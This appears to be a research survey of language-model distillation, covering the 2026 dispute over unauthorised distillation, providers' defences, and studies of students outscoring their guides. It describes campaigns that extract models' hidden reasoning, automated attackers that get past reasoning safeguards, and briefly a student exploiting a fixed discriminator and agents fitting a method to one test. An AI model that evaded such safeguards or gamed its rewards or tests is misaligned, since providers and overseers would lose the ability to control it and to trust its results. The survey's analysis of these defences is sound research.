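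*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) shows the scale at which a small research team can generate training traces with large models. Two open-weight guides, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B, each wrote about 283,000 correct traces. Long traces take more compute to train on and teach the student to be wordy, so the team had two other models shorten them to 9–21% of their original length. Training on the shortened traces took 12–30% as many tokens as training on the originals.

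With an open-weight guide, the trainer can read the whole trace, obtain token probabilities and keep the same version throughout the work. But the trainer has to run the guide or rent a machine that can, and a model with 397 billion parameters needs a lot of memory. The guide may also be weaker than the best commercial models. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook cited earlier, argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are so strong that developers no longer need Claude or GPT for this purpose. He adds that open models may be easier to distil from.

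### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

American developers have complained throughout 2026 that Chinese companies train on their models' output without permission. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI calls this *adversarial distillation*, meaning the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's output or reasoning to train or improve another. OpenAI objects partly on safety grounds, because a student may acquire a guide's skill at finding software flaws without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The medical experiment described earlier, in which a student gave more unsafe answers than its guide, is consistent with that concern.

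CNAS collected the main allegations up to June. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain its models' reasoning, but did not explicitly name those responsible.

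The US government took up the complaint in the spring. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. A White House memorandum the next day described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", based mainly in China. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba's research on copied solutions, described earlier, isn't an example of what the agencies allege, because its guide was a model whose weights OpenAI had published.

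OpenAI announced at the end of September that it had stopped a campaign that began in the first week of July. On two days in July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests, according to 日本時事新聞, which notes that these were attempts, not successes. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this attribution.

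Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters. The technique is common, and American companies use it on their own models, but their complaint is about whether a customer agreed to terms that forbid distillation and whether it gave a false identity to gain access.

Sources disagree about how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

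The volume of text supports either view, depending on the comparison. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, so an equal share for each company would be 50 to 133 billion. That is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated were used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1. CNAS makes the same comparison but overstates the difference, concluding that each company's share would be larger by orders of magnitude. An equal share is a lot of text for fine-tuning, but it is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1.

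Customers of the best commercial guides see neither full token probabilities nor full traces, which is a technical reason to expect a small effect. Lambert adds that distillation mattered more before developers expanded reinforcement learning, when fine-tuning on examples accounted for much more of a model's improvement. On this view, if a developer has a good base model and good practice problems, most of the student's progress comes from its own attempts.

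CNAS's account of training suggests two replies. The first is that fine-tuning on a guide's solutions lets the student solve more problems at the start of reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples. The second is that the guide can grade attempts at tasks no simple checker can judge, such as rewriting a large codebase in another language. OpenAI's test supports the first reply, since its students still differed after reinforcement learning. But the test used only a short period of reinforcement learning, and the difference might shrink with more.

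CNAS also argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into something that didn't work. Their effort suggests some benefit, but not necessarily a large one, because the expense is small compared with the cost of training. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens cost $4 million, while CNAS puts a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

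Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on the most useful skills.

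### Defences and what they cost

Providers' first defence is to limit what leaves their systems. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and uses separate classifiers to check what users send and what the model returns. It tested these measures with automated attackers that adapted their attempts to the model's replies. Attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The models also differ, so the safeguards may not account for all of the improvement. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

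These restrictions also affect ordinary customers. In OpenAI's newer models, changing an earlier part of a conversation, such as by replacing old messages with a summary, makes the system discard the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can lower the quality of the answer. This is inconvenient for anyone who trains agents by returning to earlier points in a conversation and editing it. Anthropic says that it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to change their software. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for wrongly blocked requests.

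Providers also look for groups of accounts that act together. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Such detection conflicts with customers' privacy. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models and guarantees customers that it won't share their prompts or the replies with the models' developers.

A different approach is to let customers see the reasoning but make it worse training material. In *antidistillation sampling*, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the guide picks each token with a probability proportional to

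$$g(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(a \mid s)}$$

where $g$ is the guide's usual probability for the token. $\Delta$ estimates how much training on that token would harm a stand-in student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the guide normally continues "The film was" with "great", "slow" and "long" at probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for "slow" and 0 for the others, the probabilities become about 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The guide now writes "slow" twice as often, and every customer receives the altered text along with the distillers. The provider also has to run the stand-in student to calculate $\Delta$.

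*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) concludes that the leading methods of this type harm the guide too much to be practical. It proposes changing the trace after the guide has written it, so the guide can solve the problem in its usual way and its answer need not get worse. However, this makes the trace less useful to people who read it to check how the guide reached its answer.

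Rewriting can also leave a *watermark*, a pattern in the guide's text that a student picks up in training and that the provider can later detect in the student's own output. A watermark can provide evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. The evidence is weaker the more often the detection test gives false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, a company that did copy can claim its model is one of them. The same study finds this weakness in most earlier watermarks, which rely on statistics of individual tokens.

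Most of these defences look strongest when the student trains on the guide's text unchanged. When the trainer adapts to the defence, students recover part of the lost accuracy on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The defences that need the most computation then lose much of their apparent lead over those that need less. A provider may therefore be using extra computation, and giving its customers less readable reasoning, for protection that a determined distiller can partly undo.

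## Whether students have outperformed their guides

Students have scored higher than their guides in several experiments. This can happen for at least four reasons, and several often apply to the same experiment.

| Reason | How the student gets ahead | What the guide has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward | Training reinforces high-scoring answers, whether or not the guide would write them | Text, or nothing at all |
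| Averaging | The guide's mistakes vary and its correct answers agree, so the student's most likely answer is better than the guide's typical one | Text |
| The student's own strengths | The student learns from the guide's corrections and keeps what it does better | Labels in some studies, token probabilities in most |
| A narrow test | The student trains for one task, while the guide is a general model | Text |

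Most of the recent evidence comes from white-box methods, so it is less clear what a student can achieve with the guide's text alone.

### A separate reward and a narrow test

GPT-2 had both of these advantages when it outscored GPT-3 on film reviews, and it later scored even higher when trained with the classifier's reward and no guide. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-3 had been trained on the same reward.

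GAD's largest student also finished ahead of its guide, though by less than half a point. Both guides supplied only text.

### Averaging out the guide's errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters on text records of chess games from the website Lichess. They limited each model's training data to games by players rated up to a certain level, then rated the model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

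The gains appeared only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely continuation almost every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that copying alone can't produce them. Suppose $k$ experts contribute equally to the answers for every prompt. A perfect copy then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(y \mid x)$$

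Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

Lowering the temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among six poor moves, playing each one 10% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays its most likely move, it finds the best one every time. If the players instead all make the same poor move 60% of the time, the model will always make that move. Zhang and colleagues link the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of variety in its data.

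*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each expert was right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. After fine-tuning on the writing of 100 of these experts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer.

Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from that don't depend on a vote. If experts write mostly about what they know, the text on each subject comes mainly from people who understand it. A model may also combine facts from different experts. One expert might know which town a person comes from and another might know which country that town is in, so only the model can name the person's country.

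All of this works with text alone. A trainer can also average out the guide's errors without a student, by lowering the guide's temperature or by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. A student that beats its guide's typical answer might therefore only equal the guide's majority answer. Copying several guides probably offers more, if they make different mistakes.

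### Students stronger than their supervisor

A student can also start out as the more capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

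$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The tasks came from 22 datasets, converted into questions with two possible answers. Results were much poorer when the student had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

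Burns and colleagues explain that the supervisor's labels only need to bring out abilities the student already has from pretraining. They caution that this may be unusually easy in their experiment, because the pretraining text contains many examples of people doing such tasks well. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, but a trainer with a black-box supervisor could estimate these by asking each question many times, since there are only two possible answers.

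*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on how well the supervisor handles new examples and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. According to the same paper, a student trained for too long will fit the supervisor's mistakes.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported much larger gains on small models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a test of predicting which chat answer people prefer. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easier to fit a method to one test. Their best method also beat the human-tuned ones in mathematics and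 programming. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it added only 0.5 points, within the noise.

### Correcting the student token by token

In white-box *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the guide gives its own probabilities for the tokens at every position. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(y \mid x)\big]$$

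where $\pi$ is the student and $g$ the guide. This is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the average is over the student's answers instead of the guide's. In the usual simplified form, each token the student writes has an advantage of $\log g - \log \pi$. In the earlier film-review example, the student gives "great", "slow" and "long" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the guide gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The advantages are then about +1.1, −0.9 and −0.4.

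The guide corrects every token in text the student has written itself, and training needs no reward. But the loss is lowest when the student matches its guide exactly, so it penalises the student for differing even when the student is right.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that a student that already outperforms its guide can get worse when trained to match it. R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 before training, and its smaller guide, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3%. Training the student to match the guide lowered its score to about 50%.

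A black-box guide can correct the student's answers only in words. *EvoOPD* (2026) has the guide read what the student wrote and return a diagnosis and corrections. The method changes the kind of feedback it requests during training, because the most useful kind changes as the student does. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that a guide's text mixes its decisions, such as which button to click on a web page, with its phrasing and tone, so a student that trains on the text has to learn both.

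### Agents that overtake the guide and fall back

On-policy distillation aims only to match the guide, but students sometimes outperform it during training. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *distillation overshoot* in *Beyond the Teacher*. They trained a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to match one with 27 billion, and a small Gemma model to match one with 31 billion. The models acted as agents in text-based environments for household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

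| | Chores, Qwen | Chores, Gemma | All three, Qwen | All three, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 11.6 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 22.1 |
| Guide | 80.0 | 68.9 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Student at its best point | 86.1 | 82.8 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Student after full training | 80.7 | 73.7 | 53.3 | 56.0 |
| Student with SPOD | 91.0 | 88.9 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

The third row somewhat overstates performance, because the team used the test results to pick the best point. But the same rise and fall appeared in 9 of 11 runs with several versions of the method.

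Zhong and colleagues trace the pattern to two competing effects, which they call repair and erosion. In one task, the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Repair raised the probability that it would go to the microwave from near zero to 87% after 15 updates. Meanwhile, erosion lowered the probability of the correct command "heat apple" from 82% to 58%, because the guide gave that command a probability of only 7.6%. The erosion did little harm at this stage, as the student could now complete the task.

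The students outperformed their guides on chores that the guides usually failed. At their best point, both students completed 57.4% of these chores, compared with 16.0% for the Qwen guide and 4.7% for the Gemma guide. They also completed more than 93% of the chores that the guides usually managed. With further training, losses outweighed gains, and success on the chores the guides usually failed fell to 30.9% for the Qwen student and 38.8% for the Gemma student.

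A model with two choices reproduces this. Suppose a task requires getting both choices right, and the guide gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of attempts. The student starts out getting one right 99% of the time and the other 10% of the time, so it succeeds in 9.9% of attempts. If it improves on the weak choice much faster than it gets worse on the strong one, it is good at both for a while, and its success rate peaks at 82%. The rate then falls towards 69% as the student becomes more like the guide. The training loss falls the whole time, so it can't be used to detect the decline. In this model, a student that starts at or below the guide's level on both choices never overtakes the guide.

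The real students differed somewhat from this, because many of their useful departures from the guide developed during training. In the Gemma runs on chores, the successful commands that Zhong and colleagues later chose to protect had a median probability of only 0.2% before training.

The proposed remedy, SPOD ("success-preserving on-policy distillation"), drops the guide's correction for commands in successful attempts that the guide considers less probable than the student does. If the student's probability for one of these commands falls below 50%, SPOD also pushes it back up. Dropping the corrections brought most of the gain. With this step alone, Qwen scored 87.8% on the household chores and Gemma scored 87.0%.

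SPOD also uses a separate reward to identify which attempts succeeded. With the Qwen student, GRPO used the same success signal and averaged about 60%, 5.5 points below SPOD. The guide scored 52.2%, so practice with a reward would have been enough to beat it. The guides were general models with no training on these environments, so this too is partly a narrow test.

The experiments used the guide's full list of token probabilities and a shared vocabulary. A text-only version seems possible for agents, whose commands are short. The guide could name the command it would choose in each situation, and the trainer could discard the guide's advice on every attempt that succeeded. This rule is simpler than dropping corrections command by command, and a white-box version of it scored almost as well, with 87.5% and 86.3% on the chores. Zhong and colleagues didn't test it with text alone.

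### Extrapolating what the guide has learned

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, train the student to go past the guide on purpose. (A different Yang led the work on PIVOT.) In their simplest case, the guide is the student itself after reinforcement learning on one subject. If that training made a word more likely, they make it more likely still. The student maximises the average, over its own answers, of

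$$\lambda \log \frac{g(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the student before training. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary on-policy distillation. With a larger $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to

$$g(y \mid x)\left(\frac{g(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda - 1}$$

Suppose the guide's training had raised the probability of "great" from 0.2 to 0.6, and lowered "slow" from 0.5 to 0.2 and "long" from 0.3 to 0.2. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the targets are about 0.70 for "great", 0.14 for "slow" and 0.16 for "long".

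The student was Qwen3-4B, and the guides were copies of it trained on mathematics or programming. The scores are average percentages over four mathematics contests and three programming tests.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Guide for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Guide after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | Not reported |
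| Student that matches one guide | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student that extrapolates from one guide | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| One student that copies both guides' text | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| One student that extrapolates from both guides | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The third row shows that further training improved the guide less than extrapolation improved the student, so stopping the guide's training too early does not explain the student's lead. The student's leads are still only one or two points, and the team chose $\lambda = 1.25$ after comparing several settings on these same tests. A setting of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose probability the guide's training had raised too far.

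Extrapolation didn't let small students overtake a much larger guide. The guide had 30 billion parameters and scored 59.7% in mathematics. With extrapolation, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 25.4% and one with 4 billion scored 45.3%. Students of the same sizes that copied the guide's text scored 13.5% and 35.1%.

Feng and colleagues use a similar idea to learn from a guide that is weaker than the student. Their reward for each token is the log of the ratio between the guide's probability after reinforcement learning and its probability before, so it reflects only what that training changed. The guide, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3%, and both students started above it. With this reward, R1-Distill-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. R1-Distill-7B had fallen to about 50% when it was trained to match the guide instead.

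Neither result applies directly to a black-box guide. Feng and colleagues need token probabilities from two versions of the guide, and a provider normally offers only the finished one. Yang and colleagues' basic method needs only one version. A discriminator like GAD's could in principle estimate their reward from text, if it learned to tell the guide's answers from the starting student's. But it would score whole answers instead of individual tokens. It would also have to stay fixed during training, and GAD's students learned to exploit a fixed discriminator.

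### An 8-billion-parameter student ahead of its guide

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a student's and a guide's log-probabilities on 8,192 solutions to mathematics problems. The log-probabilities differed 3.5 times as much at stylistic tokens, such as formatting and linking phrases, as at mathematical ones. Much of the token-by-token correction in ordinary on-policy distillation therefore goes into matching the guide's writing style, which is a weakness of the method.

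Their method, SD-OPD, sets the size of each correction by comparing the student with its *base model*, the version that existed before the developer trained it to answer questions. In a simplified example that leaves out a centring step, the base model gives "great" a probability of 0.1, the student 0.2 and the guide 0.6. The student's earlier training raised the word and the guide would raise it further, so SD-OPD reinforces it. The strength is $\log(0.2/0.1)$, about 0.7, and doesn't depend on how far the student is from the guide. If the student's training had raised "slow" but the guide would lower it, SD-OPD would leave "slow" alone.

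The guide in the main comparison was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the students trained on about 17,000 contest problems with no reward for correct answers. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Matching the guide | SD-OPD | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 25.0% | 43.2% | 53.1% | 73.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 36.1% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 73.8% |
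| 8 billion parameters | 37.0% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 73.8% |

The largest student scored 76.11%, 2.3 points above the guide's 73.82%. It led on four of the tests and trailed on AIME 2026 and MATH-500. The difference in size is also smaller than it looks, because the guide uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

The student probably had a good deal of hidden ability, because Qwen3-8B can reason at length in a separate thinking mode, which was off during the tests. In another run from the study, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to about 6,000 within 20 rounds, so training may have brought out reasoning that the students had already learned. The guide's judgement was still essential. When Fang and colleagues removed it in an experiment with the smallest student, the answers shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens and its scores fell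 to zero on every test.

SD-OPD needs the student's base model, which developers of open models often publish. It also requires knowing whether the guide gives each token a higher or lower probability than the student does, so the result doesn't apply when the guide provides only text.

### Two ceilings

The main contrary evidence depends on the difference between single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy. Suppose a student tries each of three problems ten times. It solves the first every time, the second twice and the third never. Its single-attempt accuracy is the average of 100%, 20% and 0%, which is 40%. Its many-attempt accuracy, the share of problems it solves at least once, is 67%. If training makes the student solve the second problem every time, its single-attempt accuracy rises to 67% but its many-attempt accuracy doesn't change.

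*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) trained three small Qwen3 students by on-policy distillation from a Qwen3-8B guide, using the guide's token probabilities and no task reward. Some students answered directly, while others learned to think at length first. The table averages scores on three mathematics tests, with 32 or 48 attempts at each problem. The thinking students in the table had first trained on short solutions from another source.

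| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Guide, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.5% |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

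The students all scored below the guide, and the smaller the student, the larger the gap. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and test, single-attempt accuracy after training was also lower than many-attempt accuracy before training. Problems that a student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of its gain.

In thinking mode, the students fell short partly because they failed to stop writing. The smallest student gave no answer in 33% of attempts before training and 58% after. Many unfinished attempts contained the correct number, but the student kept writing until the length limit. The guide's probabilities gave the student almost no signal to stop once it had written too much. The limit set by the guide therefore partly reflects how these students were trained to think, and a better way to teach stopping might raise their scores.

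A guide can help a student learn tasks that it rarely or never completed before training. In three rounds of tests before training, the Qwen agent in *Beyond the Teacher* completed no heating, cooling or cleaning chores; afterwards, it completed about 70% of them. Text from a guide can also produce such a large improvement. In the PIVOT comparison described earlier, the student initially solved 0.1% of Survo puzzles per attempt, so even 48 attempts at each would have solved at most about 5% of them. After copying the guide's solutions and then practising with a reward, it solved 39.8% in single attempts.

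Predicting when a student will outscore its guide is harder. The two-decision model suggests that the student needs to be better than the guide at something. In contest mathematics, a small model may have few advantages over a larger guide from the same family. Household chores, by contrast, involve many separate choices, and the guides in that study had clear weaknesses that the students could avoid.

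The result also depends on whether the student lacks a skill or facts. In artificial tasks, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained four models with guides that had either a skill or a set of facts that the students lacked. The share of exactly correct answers rose from near zero to more than 95% in all four models when the guide had the skill, but never exceeded about 30% when it had the facts. Where an answer depended on a missing fact, the guide gave the right digits high probability, while the student still spread its probability over several candidates. Training on answers written by the guide may work better for facts, because the guide can state a fact that the student would be unlikely to write by itself.

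## Which guides help which students

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether trainers should pick the guide with the highest scores, as most would, using 11 guides and five students. Each guide wrote solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student learned to copy one guide's solutions. The team did this three times with fresh solutions and averaged the results. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for three of the students, all base models.

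| Guide | Guide's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

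Students trained with a 4-billion-parameter guide did about as well as those trained with a 671-billion-parameter one, and the smallest student did better with the smaller guide. A guide's own score somewhat predicted how well the largest student did with it (a rank correlation of 0.49), but had almost no relation to how well the smallest did (0.03).

The poor results from gpt-oss-120b are surprising, because the Alibaba student described earlier learned a great deal from the same guide. That student trained on at least ten times as many answers, and its developer had already taught it to follow instructions. A guide's unfamiliar way of writing may matter less when the student has more examples and can already follow instructions.

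### When a better guide stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied guide quality in a simpler setting. They trained guides and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on ordinary web text. Their measure was *cross-entropy*, the average negative log of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The students matched the guides' full token probabilities, which requires white-box access. The results fit this formula to within about 1%:

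$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the guide's. $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached on the same amount of text without a guide. The other symbols are fitted constants.

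The student's loss is the guide's loss plus the student's shortfall in imitating the guide. As the guide improves, its loss falls but the shortfall grows. A larger student or more data reduces the shortfall. With invented numbers, a guide with a loss of 3.0 might leave a shortfall of 0.05, for a student loss of 3.05. A guide at 2.5 might leave 0.20, for 2.70, and a guide at 2.2 might leave 0.60, for 2.80. The third guide is the best model, but its student is worse than the second guide's.

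A better guide therefore stops helping when the shortfall starts to grow faster than the guide's loss falls. The shortfall's growth pattern changes around $L_T/\tilde{L}_S = d_1$, so the point of change depends on the guide's loss relative to the loss the student could reach alone. Larger students can benefit from guides with lower losses, and the ideal guide's loss falls as a power of the student's size.

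*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the guide. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the guide's size affected the student only through the guide's loss, so a small guide trained for longer could replace a larger one. They also found that with enough data, training directly on text does at least as well as distillation.

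The formula describes guide quality with a single number. This works for guides that were all trained on the same kind of web text, but it can't explain why gpt-oss-120b was a worse guide than Qwen3-4B-Thinking when their own scores were almost equal. Reasoning guides also differ in how they write, most obviously in length.

### Long solutions and small students

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained student models to copy solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long and short solutions from two guides of about 32 billion parameters each. They also compared solutions from a guide with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for eight of the ten students.

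| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large guide | Small guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
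| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Short solutions were better for students of up to 3 billion parameters, and long ones for students of 7 billion or more. The large guide became the better choice at a smaller student size, around 3 billion. One test has only 40 problems, so a single answer on it moves the average by half a point. Several of the score gaps near the sizes where the better choice changes are about that small.

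Training on a mixture of solutions worked better than training on either kind alone. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones, and 45.8 with one large-guide solution for every four small-guide ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics student had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so a lack of background knowledge may be part of the reason students struggle with them.

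Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared three datasets whose solutions averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. With the ordinary copying loss, their four students did better as the solutions grew longer. At least two of those students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, a size at which long solutions also helped in the 2025 study. The amount of data may matter too. DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters, described earlier, did well on a hard contest after training on 800,000 samples, about a hundred times as many as in the 2025 study.

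The choice of loss also changed the outcome. Some recent methods maximise the probability of each token instead of its logarithm, which reduces the influence of tokens that the student rates as unlikely. Yu and colleagues found that this helped with short solutions but hurt with long ones. Long solutions contain many unlikely tokens that mark a change in reasoning, such as "wait" or "alternatively", and a student that doesn't learn them can fail to follow a line of reasoning. After training this way on the longest solutions, two students wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 under the ordinary loss.

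A student can also pick up the length of a guide's reasoning without the guide's ability. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi-K3, the best guide, reasoned for a median of 3,764 tokens. Its student reasoned for 4,109 but scored about the same as a student of GLM-5.2, a weaker guide.

### A 4B guide that taught worse than a 1.7B guide

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared guides that correct the student's own answers token by token, using the white-box method from the previous section. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The two strongest guides were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B after further reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests. The student averaged 4.5 before training, and GRPO without a guide raised its average to 22.4.

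| Guide | Guide's own score | Student, plain method | Student, extremes capped | Student, extremes compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B after GRPO | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4B after GRPO | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The methods in the last two columns limit the influence of tokens on which the guide and student disagree strongly. Capping cuts off large corrections at a fixed value, and compression replaces each correction $x$ with $\log(1+|x|)$, keeping the sign of $x$.

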